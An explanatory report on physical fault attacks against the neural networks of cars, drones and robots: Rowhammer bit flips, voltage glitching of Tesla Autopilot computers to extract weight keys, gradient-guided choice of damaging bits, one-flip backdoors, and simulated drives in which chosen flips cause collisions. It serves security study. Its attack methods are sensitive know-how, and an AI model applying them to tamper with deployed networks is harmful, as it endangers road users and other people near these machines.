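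None of the five GPU studies tested a computer from a car, drone or robot. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Nvidia's advice to switch on ECC, issued after GPUHammer, also covered Jetson, its line of computers for robots and other machines. Nvidia evidently thought the precaution worthwhile for these computers, but its advice doesn't show that the attack works on them.

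The bigger difficulty for an attacker is probably access. Cloud companies let strangers rent their graphics cards and run any program on them, but a car's driving computer normally runs only the manufacturer's software. In a Tesla, the entertainment system is a separate computer, connected to the driving computer by a network cable. A malicious program on the entertainment system could hammer only that system's memory, so to hammer the driving computer's memory, the attacker would first have to break into the driving computer and run a program there.

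If that break-in gave attackers full control, they would usually not need Rowhammer, because they could overwrite the weights directly. Rowhammer is useful to attackers with more limited access. They might control only a minor program with few permissions, or they might control the operating system but face hardware that prevents even it from accessing the weights. Tesla's computer, for example, keeps the decrypted weights in memory that only the neural-network processor can use. If that memory is a reserved part of the GDDR6, Rowhammer might work in principle. If it is on the processor chip itself, Rowhammer wouldn't work, because on-chip memory doesn't store its bits as leaking charges.

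A robot can be an easier target. Many research robots run software packages from dozens of authors on the same board as the neural network that moves the arm. One malicious package would give an attacker roughly the initial access that the GPU studies assume.

### How glitching works

A processor works in steps timed by its clock. During each step, signals travel through chains of transistors and must arrive before the next tick, when the chip stores the result. Most glitching methods make some signals arrive too late.

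If the supply voltage drops for an instant, the transistors switch more slowly, and the chip stores a value that isn't ready yet. An extra clock tick that comes too early has the same effect. An attacker can also hold a small coil close to the chip and use an electromagnetic pulse to induce brief currents in its wiring. A laser is the most precise tool because it can disturb a few chosen transistors, but the attacker has to open the chip's package first and needs specialized laboratory equipment.

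The result is often a wrong value or a skipped instruction. A skipped instruction can be useful to an attacker because almost every secure device has an instruction that, in effect, stops it from continuing if a signature is wrong. Security researchers have spent decades learning to make chips skip that instruction.

A glitch has to come at the right instant, and most attempts fail. The attacker can usually restart the device and try again, thousands of times if necessary, which is easy on a workbench but close to impossible in a moving car. A glitch in the middle of a calculation also spoils only one frame, so an attacker who wanted to keep a car's network wrong this way would have to repeat the well-timed glitch many times, with equipment fixed to the board. It makes much more sense for the attacker to glitch the computer while the vehicle is parked and to cause a fault that lasts.

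### Glitching Tesla's Autopilot computers

The best-documented attacks on real driving computers follow this pattern. They cover three generations of the hardware behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and all target the computer's startup checks.

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip used in early versions of Autopilot. The chip contains a hidden start-up program that Nvidia used for factory tests and disabled before sale. The researchers switched it back on with a voltage glitch, which let them run their own code with the highest privileges and extract keys that protect later stages of the start-up. Nvidia also sold the chip on Jetson TX2 boards, which were popular with builders of robots and drones.

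Tesla then designed its own chips, starting with Hardware 3 in 2019. In December 2023, Kühnapfel, Werling and Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin described a voltage-glitching attack on the Autopilot computer at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. The attack gave them full control of the computer's operating system and let them extract software, user data and a key that identifies the board to Tesla's servers.

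The third attack, on Hardware 4, has the most detailed public results. Hardware 4 appeared in 2023 and has two of Tesla's second-generation chips. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues explain in their slides, *Glitching AP4*, how the start-up check works and how they defeated it.

When the computer starts, a small program built permanently into the chip loads a certificate from flash memory and compares its fingerprint with one recorded in the chip. If they match, it uses the certificate to check the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. All the later checks therefore depend on the first comparison. The researchers replaced Tesla's certificate with their own and briefly cut the power to the chip's security processor during start-up. This usually failed, but occasionally the processor continued as if the fingerprints had matched, and from then on it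 accepted any software the researchers had signed.

They counted 292 successes in 60,083 attempts, or about one in 206. Their equipment made 33 attempts a second, so one succeeded about every six seconds on average. They measured this on a single chip, and other chips may be harder or easier to attack. The attack was mostly the same as on Hardware 3, although they had to remove more components from the board. They also found that Tesla had added no new protection against it.

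Kühnapfel and colleagues list three keys that an attacker can extract, one of them with a question mark:

- **The board key**, with which the computer proves its identity to Tesla's servers.
- **The weight encryption key**, which decrypts the driving networks.
- **The key that protects the flash storage**, the uncertain one.

Two keys from which the chip derives others seem to be safe, because the chip keeps them in slots where its encryption hardware can use them but no program can read them.

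The weight encryption key matters most here. The car downloads its networks from Tesla in encrypted form and receives the key separately, also encrypted. One of the chip's processors decrypts the key and briefly holds it in its ordinary memory, where an attacker who controls the processor can read it. The attacker can then decrypt the downloaded file on another computer, so the hardware lock on the decrypted weights does little to prevent theft.

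So the attack breaks the confidentiality of the weights. The researchers say the access it gives makes it possible to study adversarial attacks, accident investigations and privacy violations. They describe the attack mainly as a threat to Tesla's intellectual property.

The slides don't show an altered driving model or involve a moving car. To go further, an attacker would have to get the computer to accept changed weights, and the slides don't establish whether reading the key is enough for that. The attacker would also need another successful glitch at every restart, because the replaced certificate doesn't match the fingerprint in the chip and the computer would otherwise reject it. A lasting attack would therefore probably need a small device hidden on the board.

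If they managed all this, they could replace the driving network with any other network. The fault would only give them access, by disrupting a security check for an instant without changing the weights. The later damage would come from ordinary software, so a defence that checks for flipped bits in the weights would miss the attack.

### Physical faults on small embedded networks

Other researchers have aimed glitches at the neural network itself, almost always on small, cheap chips. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 earlier studies, which fall into the following groups.

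| | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| **Method** | |
| Laser | 6 |
| Clock glitch | 5 |
| Electromagnetic pulse | 4 |
| Electromagnetic pulse and laser | 1 |
| Voltage glitch | 1 |
| **Target** | |
| Microcontroller | 12 |
| Programmable chip (FPGA) | 4 |
| Neural-network accelerator | 1 |

In 15 of the 17 studies, researchers tried to make the network give wrong answers, and in the other two they tried to steal its parameters. By the standard that Hommes and colleagues apply, none of the studies' attacks could make the network assign a chosen input to a class of the attacker's choice.

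Several of the attacks cut a calculation short. The last step of a classifier is often a loop that turns the raw scores into probabilities, one class at a time. Fukuda and colleagues used a clock glitch to end this loop after the first class. The other classes kept a score of zero, so the network chose the first class for every input. Another group later repeated this on a more powerful 32-bit chip. Gaine and colleagues showed that a single electromagnetic pulse can similarly end one of the network's main calculations early.

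Such attacks may not work on larger networks. In one early laser study, the attackers needed five to 15 faults to change the network's answer, and the attack worked less well on networks with more neurons. A driving network has far more neurons than any of the networks tested.

Two of the studies come closer to the hardware in a real machine. Bhasin and Picek used electromagnetic pulses to attack the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a commercial accelerator for neural networks, without knowing how it works internally. About 21% of the pulses caused a wrong classification. That success rate is far higher than the one in 206 on Tesla's chip, but causing any misclassification is much easier than getting past a particular security check. Goswami and colleagues corrupted weights in permanent storage, which reduced accuracy by up to 40%. Such a fault survives a restart, so the attacker needs access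 only once.

The number format also affects how well a network withstands physical faults. Breier and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses on networks in four formats and found that 8-bit integers withstood a single fault better than floating-point numbers did, as expected from the arithmetic of the two formats.

The new attack by Hommes and colleagues is more selective than any of these. It uses a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger is present. The fault itself is the trigger here, whereas the usual trigger is something in the input, such as a sticker on a sign, where defenders can look for it. The attacker first trains the network to respond to a pattern in its intermediate values that appears only if a glitch disturbs the chip at a particular point. Until then the network behaves normally, and the camera image contains nothing suspicious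 even during the attack. Representative methods for detecting backdoors missed it, although the researchers could adapt some of them by making strong assumptions about the fault.

Researchers have used electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches to trigger backdoors planted in neural networks on a common microcontroller. The networks recognized handwritten digits and tiny photographs. The researchers suggest that the same technique could make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit, but they didn't test that. The attacker would need access twice, once to plant the backdoor before the network is installed and once to glitch the chip as the car approaches the sign. Somebody who can tamper with the network in advance could instead plant a backdoor triggered by a sticker and never go near the car's electronics. The main advantage of the fault-triggered version is that it is harder to discover.

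### Drones and robots

None of the 17 studies used the controller of a drone or robot. The microcontroller that Hommes and colleagues attacked belongs to a family also used in the flight controllers of many small drones, but those flight controllers normally run conventional control code, not a neural network.

One published attack targeted a commercial drone. In *Drone Security and Fault Injection Attacks* (2023), Gonzalez, of the security company IOActive, aimed electromagnetic pulses at a DJI Mavic Pro while it was processing a firmware update. A well-timed pulse corrupted the update software's memory, and Gonzalez concluded that an attacker could use this to run their own code on the drone's main processor. As with Tesla's computers, the fault hit software that protects the machine from tampering. The drone was not in flight, and the experiment did not involve a neural network.

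Small drones and delivery robots are often easier to get physical access to than cars. A thief can carry a small drone away, and a delivery robot works unattended in public. But published work on real hardware has not yet shown an attacker using that access to corrupt the machine's neural network. Researchers have flipped bits in network weights on workstation graphics cards, glitched toy networks on microcontrollers, and broken into the computers of real cars and a real drone. In the experiments that connect a corrupted network to a moving machine, researchers changed the weights in software and observed what the machine did.

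## Why can a few chosen bit flips do what hundreds of random ones cannot?

A neural network can have hundreds of millions of bits in its weights, and an attacker can usually flip only a few of them. The harm depends mostly on which ones they flip. Rakin, He and Fan demonstrated this in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) on ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. Flipping 100 of the 93.5 million weight bits at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it from 69.5% to below 0.2%, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

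### Why most random flips do little harm

A neuron adds up many inputs, often hundreds or thousands, each multiplied by its own weight, so one wrong weight affects only one term of the sum. Most flips also don't change the weight much. The bits of an 8-bit weight are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 quantization steps, so half of all random flips change it by 8 steps or fewer.

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) derives the error to expect. If every bit flips independently with a small probability *p*, the expected squared error in a neuron's output, measured in steps, is approximately

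*p* × 21,845 × (*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*ₙ²),

where the *x*'s are the neuron's inputs. The number 21,845 is the sum of the squared bit values, 1² + 2² + 4² + … + 128². The top bit alone accounts for 16,384 of it, so three quarters of the expected damage comes from one bit in eight.

For 100 flips in ResNet-18, *p* is about one in a million, and the typical error is 0.15 times the square root of the bracket. If the weights are typically 20 steps in size, with mixed signs, the correct output is around 20 times that same square root, so the error is less than 1% of the output. This is an average over neurons, most of which have no error, while a few have a large one.

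Random flips occasionally do serious damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small language model with 8-bit weights, each flipping three in every 10,000 bits at random, or a couple of hundred thousand bits per trial. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 ruined its ability to predict text. Some of these collapses could be reproduced by flipping a single bit, because the random flips had happened to hit the kind of bit an attacker looks for.

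Floating-point models are much less tolerant of random flips than quantized models, because of the top exponent bit. *One Flip Away from Chaos* (Gongye and Fei, 2024) cites earlier work in which flipping that bit caused severe damage for nearly half of the weights tested. Each 32-bit weight has one such bit, so roughly one random flip in 64 would be destructive, and 100 random flips would include at least one destructive flip about 80% of the time. The claim that hundreds of random flips are harmless therefore applies only to quantized models.

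### How an attacker finds the damaging bits

The attacker starts with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a sample of inputs. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. For a small change,

change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight.

Software for training neural networks calculates the gradients of all the weights in one pass, so the attacker can estimate the effect of every possible flip without trying each one. Here are three invented 8-bit weights:

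| Weight | Stored bits | Gradient (per step) | Change if the top bit flips | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 01100100 | 0.001 | −128 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 00000011 | −0.020 | −128 | +2.56 |
| −40 | 11011000 | 0.005 | +128 | +0.64 |

The largest weight is the least useful target for an attacker. Flipping its top bit would lower the weight and slightly improve the network, because the loss rises only when this weight increases. Flipping the bit worth 16 steps does the most harm in that weight, adding 0.016 to the loss. Flipping the top bit of the smallest weight adds 160 times as much. Regardless of the weight's size, the estimated harm depends on the gradient and on whether the stored bit allows a change in the harmful direction.

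A floating-point weight's size matters when an attacker flips its sign bit. The flip turns *w* into −*w*, a change of −2*w*, so larger weights change more. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes an attack that ranks weights for sign flips by a mixture of size and gradient. It uses random noise as input, so the attacker needs no real images. The score that Zhao and colleagues used on openpilot also combines the two, by multiplying the gradient by the weight.

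The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and 128 steps is half the range of an 8-bit weight. Rakin and colleagues therefore used gradients to shortlist flips, then ran the network to measure the real loss for each one. They recalculated the gradients after every flip, since one flip alters the effect of the next. Attackers may also avoid the biggest changes. *SBFA* (2025) and *TFL* (2026), two attacks on language models, consider only flips that keep a weight within the normal range for its layer. According to *TFL*, the huge values that come from flipping top exponent bits can cause run-time errors, which might reveal the attack.

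Random flips also mostly cancel each other out. To a first approximation, a random flip is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so if 100 random flips each change the loss by a similar amount *d*, up or down, the total change is typically about 10*d*. An attacker's 13 flips add up because they all raise the loss, and each is among the most harmful available.

An error in an early layer can grow as it passes through the network. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 20 chosen bits in the first layer of VGG-16, which sorted pictures into ten categories, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing. The same number of flips in the last layer left accuracy at 85%. They caution that this explanation may be too simple for other designs. In ResNet models, which have connections that skip layers, the most harmful bits were spread fairly evenly across the network.

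### Three things an attacker may want

The simplest aim is to reduce accuracy in general, which the attacker does by raising the loss on all inputs at once. A targeted attack aims to make the network give one particular wrong answer to one particular input, preferably without affecting other inputs. A backdoor also leaves ordinary inputs alone, but it works on any input that contains the trigger. The attacker defines a different loss for each aim and can use the same gradient-based estimate for all of them.

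A general loss of accuracy is the easiest of these to notice, because a few test images would reveal it. The other two may not show up in such a test. *One-Bit Flip Is All You Need* (2023) describes how an attacker can get a chosen wrong output with about one flip if they also take part in training. The attacker releases a model that works normally but is already close to making the desired mistake.

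### Making a classifier useless

Most of the evidence is about general loss of accuracy in image classifiers. Rakin and colleagues attacked four networks with 8-bit weights, and the table gives the median number of flips over five attempts.

| Network | Bits in the weights | Accuracy before | Flips needed to get below 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
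| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

Extra size did not protect the ResNet models, and the two larger ones needed slightly fewer flips. Coarser weights did not help either. In a second set of tests, on pictures in ten categories, networks with 4-bit, 6-bit and 8-bit weights mostly failed after fewer than 20 flips. The attack used at most a few hundred images, none of them from the training data. But Rakin and colleagues changed the bits in software, so they assumed that the attacker could flip any bit.

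In *A Deep Neural Network Attack Simulation against Data Storage of Autonomous Vehicles*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) simulated changes to the stored parameters of three algorithms for classifying traffic signs and assisting with lane keeping. A single bit flip could cut classification accuracy to less than 10%. The damage depended on the bit's position in the number, the layer, and whether a 0 became a 1 or the reverse, as one would expect from the gradient estimate.

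An attacker may not have to choose individual bits. Quantized networks keep a few numbers at higher precision, including the biases, which a network adds to its weighted sums. Biases are often 32-bit integers, so flipping a high-order bit can change one enormously, and the error then affects every output that uses it. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) compared random flips in different parts of six networks for images and speech. Up to 64 flips spread over all the parameters barely changed the median accuracy of five networks. When the random flips were confined to the high-precision numbers, 32 or fewer reduced each network except ResNet-50 to chance level in at least 90% of runs. For ResNet-50, the share was just under 90%.

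This weakens the contrast between chosen and random flips. Random flips look harmless largely because nearly all of them land in the 8-bit weights, which take up more than 90% of the bits. An attacker can work out where the sensitive numbers are from the network's architecture alone. Abumandour and colleagues also carried out the attack with real Rowhammer on a desktop computer, and the median accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 96.1% to 21.6%.

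Gongye and Fei tested the whole model file of a small quantized network, not just its parameters. They flipped one bit at a time and ran each damaged version on an AMD-Xilinx accelerator, a type of chip that they say Subaru uses in production cars. For between a fifth and a quarter of the bits, flipping the bit caused a crash, a frozen system or a serious loss of accuracy. For a common file format on ordinary processors, the share was about two fifths. The scaling factors, which set the size of a quantization step, were especially sensitive, and one flip there could reduce the network to guessing. But the network only recognized handwritten digits, and its file was under 6 kilobytes. In a driving network the weights take up far more of the file, so the share of dangerous bits is probably much smaller.

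### A backdoor with one flip

Planting a backdoor in a trained network used to take tens or hundreds of bit flips. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) reduced this to one with OneFlip, an attack that works on full-precision models (32-bit floating-point weights).

OneFlip combines a modest change to one weight with a trigger designed to exploit it. In the researchers' illustration, flipping a lower exponent bit doubles a weight in the last layer from 0.75 to 1.5. The neuron that feeds this weight normally outputs about 0.1, so the flip adds less than 0.1 to the score of the attacker's chosen class, and the model's answers on ordinary images stay the same. The trigger is a faint pattern added to the image that raises the neuron's output to 10. The weight then adds 15 to the chosen class's score, more than the same neuron contributes to any other class, and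 the model picks the chosen class.

Across four sets of images, inputs with the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.06 percentage points. On one of the sets, photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the attack succeeded 99.35% of the time and lowered accuracy by 0.16 points. The attack needed both the trigger and the flip, since each alone succeeded less than 5% of the time on the traffic signs. A standard method for designing a universal pattern against an intact network succeeded 28.5% of the time.

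Li and colleagues flipped bits with real Rowhammer attacks on two computers, one with DDR3 memory and one with DDR4, but the trigger was part of the digital image. On a road, an attacker would have to get the pattern into the camera's picture, and it would have to keep working as distance, angle and light changed. Li and colleagues rate the practical risk as low because the attacker needs the model's weights and a program running on the same machine.

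Quantized models are more relevant to many vehicles and robots. For these models, Li, Luo and Zeng (2025) developed SoleFlip in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*. It also needs only one flip, and it succeeded 98.9% of the time on average, with no average loss of accuracy. The tests used images of everyday objects, animals and house numbers, not traffic signs. In *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon*, Wang et al. (2025) attacked through the scaling factors instead. They used 50 flips to plant backdoors in quantized vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model.

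### One flip in the program code

A network also depends on the program that does its arithmetic, and this program is stored in the same memory as the weights. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, attacked a widely used library for multiplying matrices. Their attack, FrameFlip, changes one bit of an instruction, turning "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal", so the program takes the wrong branch.

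The average accuracy of three traffic-sign networks fell from 94.06% to 0.87%. This is worse than the 2.33% expected from guessing, because the damaged code makes the same mistake on every image. On the 1,000-category photographs, accuracy fell to zero.

The attacker needs to know which library the machine uses, but not the network's weights or architecture, because the same vulnerable instructions disabled different networks. Retraining the network wouldn't help the victim. FrameFlip worked on ordinary processors running Linux. Li and colleagues had not tried it on graphics processors, where GPUBreach later did similar damage.

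Some developers compile a network into its own program instead of using a shared library. Chen attacked such programs on a computer with DDR4 memory and reported in 2025 that ruining a program took 1.4 bit flips on average, compared with about 12 for an earlier attack on weights.

### What these attacks assume

Most attacks on weights assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and the weights. This is realistic for openpilot, whose model is public, and for a manufacturer whose weights have leaked. A software update can still make the attacker's copy out of date. After Li and colleagues retrained the traffic-sign network, the flips they had prepared for OneFlip succeeded only about 5% of the time on average, even when they also tried other bits in the same weights, though the best combination of flip and trigger still succeeded more than 99% of the time. FrameFlip and the attack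 on high-precision numbers do not need the weights, so keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence.

The attacker also needs a weak memory cell in the right place, so *DeepHammer* (2020), one of the first attacks to combine a search for harmful bits with real Rowhammer, skips any bit that no such cell can flip. Abumandour and colleagues give a formula for the chance of finding cells for *r* particular bits:

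*P* = [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*m*/*r*)]^*r*,

where *m* is the number of memory pages the attacker has searched and *p* is the share of bits that can flip. They cite tests of 40 DDR4 modules in which the median was 33 flippable bits per million. With one gigabyte searched, or 262,144 pages, an attacker who needs one particular bit is almost certain to find a suitable cell. An attacker who needs 13 particular bits has a chance of about one in 12,000. On the least vulnerable of the 40 modules, even the single bit has a chance of only about 3%. The formula assumes that the attacker can move the victim's data to any page they have searched, which is optimistic, but it explains why researchers have worked so hard to get from 13 flips down to one.

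Finally, the corrupted copy has to stay in use. A restart removes both FrameFlip's damaged instruction and any flipped weight in main memory. The attacker can try again, since Li and colleagues found that the same memory cells could still be flipped after a reboot.

### Why low accuracy does not predict a crash

Accuracy is the share of separate images that a network labels correctly, so it does not show when mistakes happen. In a ten-minute drive at 20 frames a second, a network with 90% accuracy mislabels 1,200 of 12,000 frames. If these frames are scattered, software that combines several frames may correct most of the errors. If they are consecutive, the car relies on wrong labels for a minute.

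Accuracy doesn't measure how much each mistake matters either. Confusing two speed limits may do no harm in slow traffic, while missing one stop sign can be fatal. After the OneFlip attack, a traffic-sign network was only 0.16 points less accurate than the original, yet it gave the attacker's answer almost every time the trigger was present. A network with 1% accuracy, by contrast, may make errors so obvious that the driver takes over at once or the car won't start the trip.

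For networks such as Supercombo, which estimate distances and speeds, the size of the error also matters, since an error of 20 centimetres is very different from one of 20 metres. Errors can also affect later inputs when the network is driving, which doesn't happen when it is tested on a fixed dataset. If a car steers slightly to the left, its next camera frame shows a different view of the road. The car may then correct the error or drift into a position that wasn't covered in training. Finding out which requires a closed-loop test, in which the network's outputs move the vehicle and so change its next inputs.

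## What happens to a car when its driving system is corrupted?

Researchers usually study the effects of a corrupted driving system in closed-loop tests, where real driving software controls a simulated car. The results vary widely. In one study, about 5,000 random faults caused no dangerous situation. In another, two chosen bit flips led to a collision in 85.5% of drives. Most faults in the first study were brief, while the flips in the second corrupted the network's weights for the rest of the drive.

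### Thousands of random faults without a hazard

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues used a tool called DriveFI to inject faults into two automated driving systems, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. Some faults flipped one or two bits in the result of a single instruction on the graphics processor. Others replaced the output of one part of the software, such as the distance to an obstacle or the throttle command. The researchers counted a hazard if the car came within one metre of an obstacle in its path or left its lane. Several weeks of random faults produced no hazards.

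All 2,400 processor tests ran on Nvidia's software. In 1.93% of them, the fault silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and the car recovered every time. In another 7.35%, the software crashed or froze. The remaining faults, about nine in ten, did not affect the controls.

The researchers didn't count the crashes and freezes as hazards because they expected a backup system to take over. Without one, even a short delay can be dangerous. In a separate test, *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) delayed a driving network's commands by up to two seconds, and traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly.

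### How the driving loop hides errors

The simplest reason the car recovered is that new camera frames keep arriving. Production systems recalculate their outputs 60 to 100 times a second, so correct values replace a wrong one after 10 to 17 milliseconds. A car on a freeway travels half a metre or less in that time.

Filtering also removes most of a brief error, but it only delays a lasting one. Driving software combines each new measurement with earlier measurements and with other sensors. Suppose that a filter moves its estimate one tenth of the way towards each new measurement, and that the car ahead is 40 metres away. If a fault makes the network report 80 metres on one frame, the estimate rises only to 44 metres. Ten correct frames later, the error has shrunk to 1.4 metres. But if the network reports 80 metres on every frame, the estimate reaches 75 metres after 20 frames.

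The controller at the end of the chain similarly smooths the commands, and the software can also correct the car's movement afterwards. In one drive with Nvidia's software, Jha and colleagues corrupted the throttle for 30 frames in a row, or four seconds at 7.5 frames a second. The car sped up, and the software braked to compensate. In another drive, a 30-frame throttle fault left the car too little time to stop, and with Baidu's software, 20 frames could be enough to do the same.

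Finally, many errors are harmless because of the car's surroundings. For example, a moment of extra throttle has no consequences if the road ahead is empty.

The harm also depends on which part of the software the error starts in. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on Nvidia Jetson boards, the kind of computer found in many robots, to control a simulated car. Bit flips did the most harm in the control software, less in planning and the least in perception. Driving was particularly sensitive to control faults on sharp bends and to planning faults while overtaking, but fairly robust while following another car. Wan and colleagues found the same order of harm in Autoware. Both groups flipped bits during calculations, so their results don't show that a perception network can tolerate wrong weights.

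### Searching for the worst moment

Jha and colleagues suspected that random testing was missing rare but dangerous combinations of fault and traffic. To look for them, they measured how much room the car has at each moment:

*δ* = *d*_safe − *d*_stop.

Here *d*_safe is the distance the car can travel before hitting anything, and *d*_stop is the distance it needs to stop when braking as hard as is comfortable. The car is safe as long as *δ* is positive. The researchers calculated *δ* forwards and sideways, and treated the lane's edges as obstacles.

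In one example, a car is driving at 33.5 metres per second (about 120 km/h) when another car moves into its lane, and *δ* falls from 20 metres to 2. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At this speed, if the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, each extra metre per second adds more than 8 metres to its stopping distance, so speeding up by only a quarter of a metre per second would use up the remaining 2 metres. A fault raises the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6 at this moment, and the car crashes.

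The researchers searched for moments at which a single fault would turn *δ* from positive to negative. They recorded normal drives and trained a statistical model to predict how the car would move after a fault. They considered 41 kinds of fault at each of 2,400 frames, or 98,400 possible faults for one drive. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days. Using the model, the researchers checked three drives in under four hours and identified 561 faults as critical.

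Simulating these 561 faults took about 54 more hours, and 460 proved hazardous. Nearly all the hazards were collisions involving a pedestrian. The dangerous faults clustered in 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when the software first detected a pedestrian or had just begun to brake. In one of the three drives, which had no other vehicle in the car's lane, the search found no critical faults.

The search worked only on Baidu's software, and its faults replaced a whole output with an extreme value, for example by setting the throttle to maximum or making a pedestrian disappear. A random bit flip in a processor would rarely have such an effect. The 460 hazards show that one badly timed error can cause a crash, but not how likely a hardware fault is to produce such an error.

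### Errors that last

In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems* (2022), Jha, Cui and colleagues compared brief and lasting faults on another driving network in three risky situations, such as a car cutting in closely. They created a brief fault by corrupting one instruction on the graphics processor once, and a lasting fault by corrupting every use of one type of instruction throughout the drive.

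Two of the 1,500 drives with a brief fault ended in an accident, compared with 17 of the 1,539 with a lasting fault. The accident rate for lasting faults was about eight times as high but still only 1.1%, partly because many of them crashed the software. Faults in the CPU caused many software crashes and freezes but no accidents, since the network did most of its calculations on the graphics processor.

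A lasting processor fault affects many calculations at once, while a wrong weight affects only the calculations that use it. But the weight too stays wrong on every frame, and an attacker can carefully choose which weight to corrupt.

### Two flipped bits in one weight

In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2024), Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues corrupted the weights of openpilot's Supercombo network and of Learning by Cheating, a research network that drives without human supervision. Before each drive, they flipped two bits in a single 32-bit weight, which stayed wrong for the whole drive.

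They picked the weight either at random or from the 50 most important, as ranked by the gradient-based score that Zhao and colleagues later used.

| Network | Corrupted weight | Drives with a hazard | Drives with an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | Random | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Learning by Cheating | One of the top 50 | 14% | 14% |
| openpilot | Random | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| openpilot | One of the top 50 | 22.7% | 0.5% |

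Neither system had a hazard or an accident when there was no fault. A hazard here meant following another car too closely or leaving the lane by more than a set margin, so it was often still possible to avoid a crash.

With Learning by Cheating, every hazard became an accident. The network outputs five points for the car to steer through, and no safety check examines them. In one drive, only the fifth point was wrong, but the car turned too widely and hit a wall. The 5.9% for random flips is surprisingly high, but it is close to the 6.25% chance that two random bits of a 32-bit weight include the top exponent bit. Flips of that bit may explain much of the damage.

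openpilot had far fewer accidents because it often handed control back to the driver, in roughly a fifth of the drives with a fault. Usually the planner couldn't find a workable path from the corrupted outputs and raised an alert. This alert appeared in 19.8% of drives with a random weight but only 4% of those with a top-50 weight. Corrupting an important weight more often produced outputs that were wrong but still plausible enough for the planner to accept. The exact share of handovers is uncertain, since the alerts listed for the top-50 weights add up to about 8% of drives, while the paper's overall figure is 18.3%.

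Schmedding and colleagues counted a handover as a success. On a road, it would succeed only if the driver took over in time.

### Flips chosen to steer or accelerate

Zhao and colleagues' method, STAFI, chooses which bits to flip by their effect on the car's movement, because the weights that are important for accuracy aren't necessarily the ones that make the car swerve. It starts with the 100 highest-scoring weights. It then tests flips in these weights on recorded driving footage and keeps the one that most lengthens the predicted path, which makes the car accelerate, or that bends the path furthest to one side. It chooses the second flip the same way. During the simulated drive, software switches to the corrupted network when a dangerous moment arises.

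The five attack goals were accelerating, steering left, steering right, accelerating while steering left, and accelerating while steering right. The four driving situations were a curve, a car ahead that slowed down, a car ahead that stopped, and a car that cut in. With 20 repeats of each combination of goal and situation, every setting covered 400 drives. A drive ended at the first collision, so the counts for the two kinds of collision can be added together.

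| Flipped bits | When they flipped | Forward collisions | Side collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random bits | Random or chosen moment | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random pair from the 20 most important weights | Random moment | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Random pair from the 20 most important weights | Chosen moment | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Two chosen bits | Random moment | 21.5% | 59% | 80.5% |
| Two chosen bits | Chosen moment | 24.5% | 61% | 85.5% |

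The overall collision rate of 85.5% depends on the mix of goals, because four of the five involved steering. Flips chosen only for acceleration caused a collision in 43.75% of drives, while flips chosen for each of the other goals did so in at least 87.5%. Collisions also happened sooner when Zhao and colleagues aimed to steer the car to one side, after about 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.3 seconds for acceleration.

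### How close is too close?

To decide when acceleration would be dangerous, Zhao and colleagues used headway, the time a car would need to cover the gap to the car ahead at its present speed:

headway = gap ÷ speed.

Each drive began at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second) with a gap of 50 metres. The headway was therefore about 3.2 seconds, slightly more than the three seconds drivers commonly learn to keep.

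The attack's example threshold was 2.5 seconds, which at 35 mph corresponds to a gap of 39 metres. The car began outside the danger zone, so the gap had to shrink by 11 metres before the flips took effect. The rule also required the car to be going faster than the one ahead. If the car ahead slowed to 20 mph and the simulated car kept its speed, the gap would shrink by 6.7 metres every second and reach 39 metres in under two seconds.

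A 39-metre gap at 35 mph is far from a crash. The study also counted following too closely as a hazard, which is partly why it found more hazards of this kind (42.25% of drives) than forward collisions (24.5%).

### Which mattered more, the bits or the timing?

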